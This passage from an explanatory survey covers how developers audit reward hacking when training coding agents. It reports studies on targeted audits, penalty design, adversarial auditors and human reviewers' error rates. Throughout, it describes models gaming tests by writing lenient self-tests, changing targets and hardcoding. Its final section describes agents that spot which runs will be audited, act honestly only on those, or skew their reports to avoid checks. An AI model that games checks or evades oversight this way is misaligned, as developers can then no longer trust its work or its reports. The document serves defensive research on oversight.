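Partial audits probably worked so well because the model mainly cheated by copying, so each audited case was evidence about the others. If an agent deleted a test in one run and searched the project's history in the next, each audit would be less informative about other runs. The audits in this experiment were also always right.

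### Auditing where gaming pays most

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, asked which answers a developer should audit when the budget covers only some of them, and what reward a caught answer should get. They used two environments:

- **LeetCode.** A model with 4 billion parameters solves programming problems. The cheap check accepts a test function that the model has written itself, so an answer can pass by supplying its own lenient test. The audit runs the problem's real tests.
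- **Countdown-Code.** A model with 3 billion parameters has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and write a test for it. It can pass by changing the target in its own file. The audit compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

In both LeetCode and Countdown-Code, training started from a model that already gamed about a quarter of its answers and continued for 40 steps. Audits could cover about a third of the passing answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

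Li and colleagues gave a caught answer a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for a pass and b is the reward for a failure. This puts a caught answer as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, instead of giving both b. With a = 1 and b = 0, the reward is −1, the same as a penalty of 1 in the calculation above.

The difference matters because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group. In the earlier group of eight attempts at the parser, the two gamed runs scored +1.73 and the six honest failures −0.58. If an audit lowers the gamed runs' rewards to 0, all eight rewards are equal, so every score is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. If it lowers them to −1, the gamed runs score −1.73 and the honest failures +0.58, so training pushes the agent away from hardcoding as strongly as it had pushed towards it.

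The method audits whole groups of attempts, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. A gamed answer gains most when few of the other attempts in its group pass. In a group of 16, a single pass scores +3.75, but each of 12 passes scores only +0.56. Each check therefore reverses a larger push in groups with few passes.

| Audits in LeetCode, with the −1 type of penalty | Gamed answers in the last ten steps |
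|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passing answers, chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups, chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

The ranges cover three training runs. Auditing groups with low pass rates first took about half as many checks as random audits. The audit budget was a share of the passing answers, so the number of audits fell as gaming disappeared.

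Targeting didn't help without the penalty. In a variant that gave caught answers the ordinary failure reward, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left gaming at 46%, compared with 42% for eight random groups.

The threshold calculation may explain why random audits failed. If a third of gamed answers lose 2 points relative to a pass, gaming still earns 1/3 on average, so it scores better than honest attempts on any problem that the model solves honestly less than a third of the time. Groups with few passes tend to come from those problems, so auditing them first concentrates checks where gaming has the largest advantage. Li and colleagues did not frame their result this way. Also, once gaming has spread to most attempts at a problem, its groups no longer have few passes, so this method would stop prioritizing them.

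Random audits can work if the penalty grows as audits get rarer. An *inverse-propensity correction* divides the change in reward by the audit rate, so that the average reward matches a full audit. In Countdown-Code, a pass earned 1.2 and a fully audited gamed answer would earn −0.8. At a 28% audit rate, the correction becomes

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.9

This brought gaming below 1%, but the model's accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than that of a model trained with low-pass audits on the same budget. A full audit came within about two points of low-pass audits, so the correction had the right aim. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to randomness in the penalties, since a few answers receive very large ones while most gamed answers receive none.

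Penalties can replace audits only up to a point, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. In a group of 16, no score can fall below −3.75, so a penalty of 1,000 does little more than a penalty of 100. A large penalty also raises the scores of the other attempts, including gamed ones that no audit caught. When the researchers combined the inverse-propensity correction with this division, gaming levelled off at 19%.

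Audits can also fail because they cover too few answers. In LeetCode, low-pass audits of 20% of passing answers removed gaming in two runs, but audits of 10% left it at 40% and 45%. With a penalty more than four times as large, auditing 10% held gaming down for about 15 steps before it returned.

The auditor in all of these experiments was a stronger automatic check, not a person. Li and colleagues could run it on every answer and assumed it was reliable. They did not test an expensive or fallible auditor, and they warn that training would push a model towards any blind spots the auditor has. They also trained for only 40 steps, so the experiments don't show whether gaming returns later. The real tests had one visible gap, since they accept a correct answer that also defines its own test function. At the end of training with random group audits, 84% to 95% of answers defined such a function,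 compared with less than 0.4% after low-pass audits.

### Audits by other models

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained the auditor against an opposing model, the Hacker, which learned to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity, learned to recognise the Hacker's answers. In ordinary training afterwards, the system multiplied each answer's reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine. On coding tasks the power was 3, so an answer with an estimate of 0.9 kept 73% of its reward and one with 0.2 kept less than 1%.

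For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ordinary training raised the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the Auditor, it rose to only 18.4%, and the share of correct solutions was slightly higher. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without the Auditor, left gaming at 32.3%. The Auditor misjudged 5.6% of genuine coding answers and 5.2% of gamed ones.

The Auditor is a lightweight classifier applied to every short answer, so it does not test rare deep audits, but it shows one way to prepare an auditor for an agent that adapts. However, the Auditor stayed fixed during the final training, and its skill carried over to only some kinds of gaming. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected needlessly long answers fairly well, but it did little better than chance on code.

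Some developers already audit long training runs with models, and they treat confirmed gaming differently. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grader that sets the reward of a confirmed case to zero and then recalculates the group's scores. The developers had already removed loopholes from the training tasks, and the share of confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout training. That share excludes any gaming the audits missed. Li and colleagues got mixed results from this kind of correction. When they gave caught answers the failure reward, gaming remained at 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs, even though they audited every passing answer.

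*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a system that excludes confirmed cases of specification gaming from training and can flag suspicious ones for further review. Exclusion stops training from rewarding the run, but it doesn't discourage the behaviour. If an honest failure lowers an agent's score and an excluded run doesn't, the agent is better off being caught than failing honestly. Cursor's coding agent learned something similar when its developer discarded runs with invalid commands.

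*Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed four cases of gaming, all from repeated attempts at one faulty task. The developers counted a case only if they could link a specific action to manipulation of the result, and left runs with missing evidence for people to review. This strict standard protects honest runs but probably misses some gaming. The finding also suggests that audits can help identify faulty tasks. When every case comes from the same task, repairing it removes the gaming without any penalty.

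### When people do the audits

A person can understand what a user wanted and notice when an agent has done a different task, even if no test covers the difference. But people and models both make mistakes in deep audits. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people did 104 audits of complete research records, about half of them sabotaged, with 90 minutes of working time for each audit. Their AUROC was 0.59. A threshold that caught 51% of the sabotaged records also flagged 31% of the honest ones. At that threshold, if only 1% of records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged.

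Sabotage by an expert is harder to find than a hardcoded leap day, so these figures are pessimistic for most gaming. By contrast, the engineers who checked the short coding runs in the TRACE collection largely agreed with one another, but Deshpande and colleagues found that reviewers rejected more examples in subjective categories, such as code that games a limit on running time or complexity.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), three AI reviewers read the full trajectories of 33 gamed runs that had passed an earlier review of the finished work. They caught 21 (64%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 40 honest runs. In the other 12 gamed runs, the gaming looked like legitimate mathematics or modelling, even in the agent's reasoning.

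False accusations change the threshold because they lower the reward for honest work. Suppose the developer audits only approved runs, since a rejected run has no reward to lose. If an audit wrongly accuses an honest run with probability f, honest work earns on average

p × (1 − q × f × (1 + c))

The table repeats the parser example with these error rates.

| Auditor | Audit rate with c = 0 | With c = 1 | With c = 2 |
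|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, no false accusations | 62% | 25% | 12% |
| Catches 64%, accuses 5% of honest runs | 90% | 36% | 18% |
| Catches 51%, no false accusations | No rate is enough | 44% | 22% |
| Catches 51%, accuses 31% of honest runs | No rate is enough | 60% | 30% |

With the least reliable auditor and a penalty of 2, the developer has to audit 30% of approved runs, and about 93 of every 1,000 honest ones receive the penalty. Honest work then earns 0.29 on average instead of 0.40. If the agent can decline a task for a reward of 0, heavier penalties or more audits could eventually make declining the best choice. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model almost always abstained when they trained it without an auditor that learned alongside it, although they don't attribute this to false accusations.

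With the same error rates, requiring two independent auditors to agree before a penalty would reduce wrongful accusations from 31% of honest runs to about 10%. However, the auditors would catch only 26% of the gaming and take twice as long.

The other obstacle is the time audits take. One Countdown-Code run with the 28% budget used 1,498 audits. At 90 minutes each, people would need about 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to correct 40 training steps for a small model. Reading one trajectory of median HackBench length in full would take about eight times as long as one of these audits.

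Companies review far less than this. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figures for monitoring its internal agents. Automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that pace, 1,498 audits would take 30 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review 0.0001% of agent activity or less. At that audit rate in the parser example, if only audits carried a penalty, the penalty would have to be about 600,000 times the reward for approval. These reviews are meant to find dangerous behaviour, not to set rewards, so the comparison only shows how far current staffing is from what an audit-based reward would need.

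The threshold depends on the audit rate among gamed runs, not among all runs. If one run in ten were gamed, a detector that flags 82% of gamed runs and 5% of other runs would flag about 13% of all runs. Auditing every flagged run would cover 82% of the gamed runs, far more than the same number of random audits would. The developer would still need some random audits, because training could teach the agent to avoid the detector.

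### An agent that can predict the audit

The calculation assumes that a gamed run is as likely to be audited as any other. This assumption fails if the agent can tell which runs the developer will check. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly.

Suppose a developer audits 50 of 200 runs, and the agent recognises 25 of those audits and works honestly on those runs. It games the other 175 runs, of which the developer audits only 25. Audits therefore cover about 14% of gamed runs, which is too low to deter gaming in the parser example with a penalty of 1. Even perfect audits would find gaming in only half of the audited runs, although the agent gamed seven eighths of all runs.

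Choosing which runs to audit at random after they finish removes this problem, as long as the tasks look alike. If deep audits always cover the same unusual tasks, an agent could learn to be honest only on those.

An agent can also influence which runs get audited if the developer relies on its reports to choose them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that explains a hiring decision by rating how much each factor mattered. If the auditor checks the highest-rated factors most often, a rational model reports that no factor mattered, because any other answer makes an audit more likely. If the model gets a bonus for complete explanations, it exaggerates factors that had no effect. Similarly, a developer who audits mainly the runs in which a coding agent reports doubts could teach the agent to stop mentioning them.

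*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a developer (the "principal") who chooses in advance how likely an audit is for each kind of report, knowing that agents will adapt to this choice. Each audit has a fixed cost. For a coding agent, this would mean auditing claims of success often enough that agents don't gain by making false ones, and auditing few admitted failures.

Auditors respond to incentives as well. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor gains from catching misconduct, pays for each audit and loses something for a false accusation. When neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the share of honest work is

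(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + loss from a false accusation)

If the auditor gains 1 from a catch and loses 0.1 on each audit and 0.2 on each false accusation, the share of honest work is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. This share doesn't depend on the agent's penalty. If gaming gains the agent an extra 0.5 and an audit that catches it lowers the reward from 1 to −1, the auditor checks 25% of runs. If the developer lowers the reward for a caught run to −3, the auditor checks only 12.5%, and a quarter of the work is still dishonest.

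Agarwal and colleagues point out that training doesn't settle reliably at this balance, so they built a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both sides. With Qwen2.5-7B models as programmer and auditor, it reduced the programmer's "hallucinations" on coding problems by 52% compared with the best baseline. A developer who pays people to audit can avoid the problem more simply, by fixing the audit rate in advance and paying auditors for careful work whether or not they find anything. The developer can check that the work is careful by adding runs with known gaming to the queue. Those runs would also provide a measurement of h, which is needed to calculate the threshold and which nobody has measured for people who audit long coding runs.
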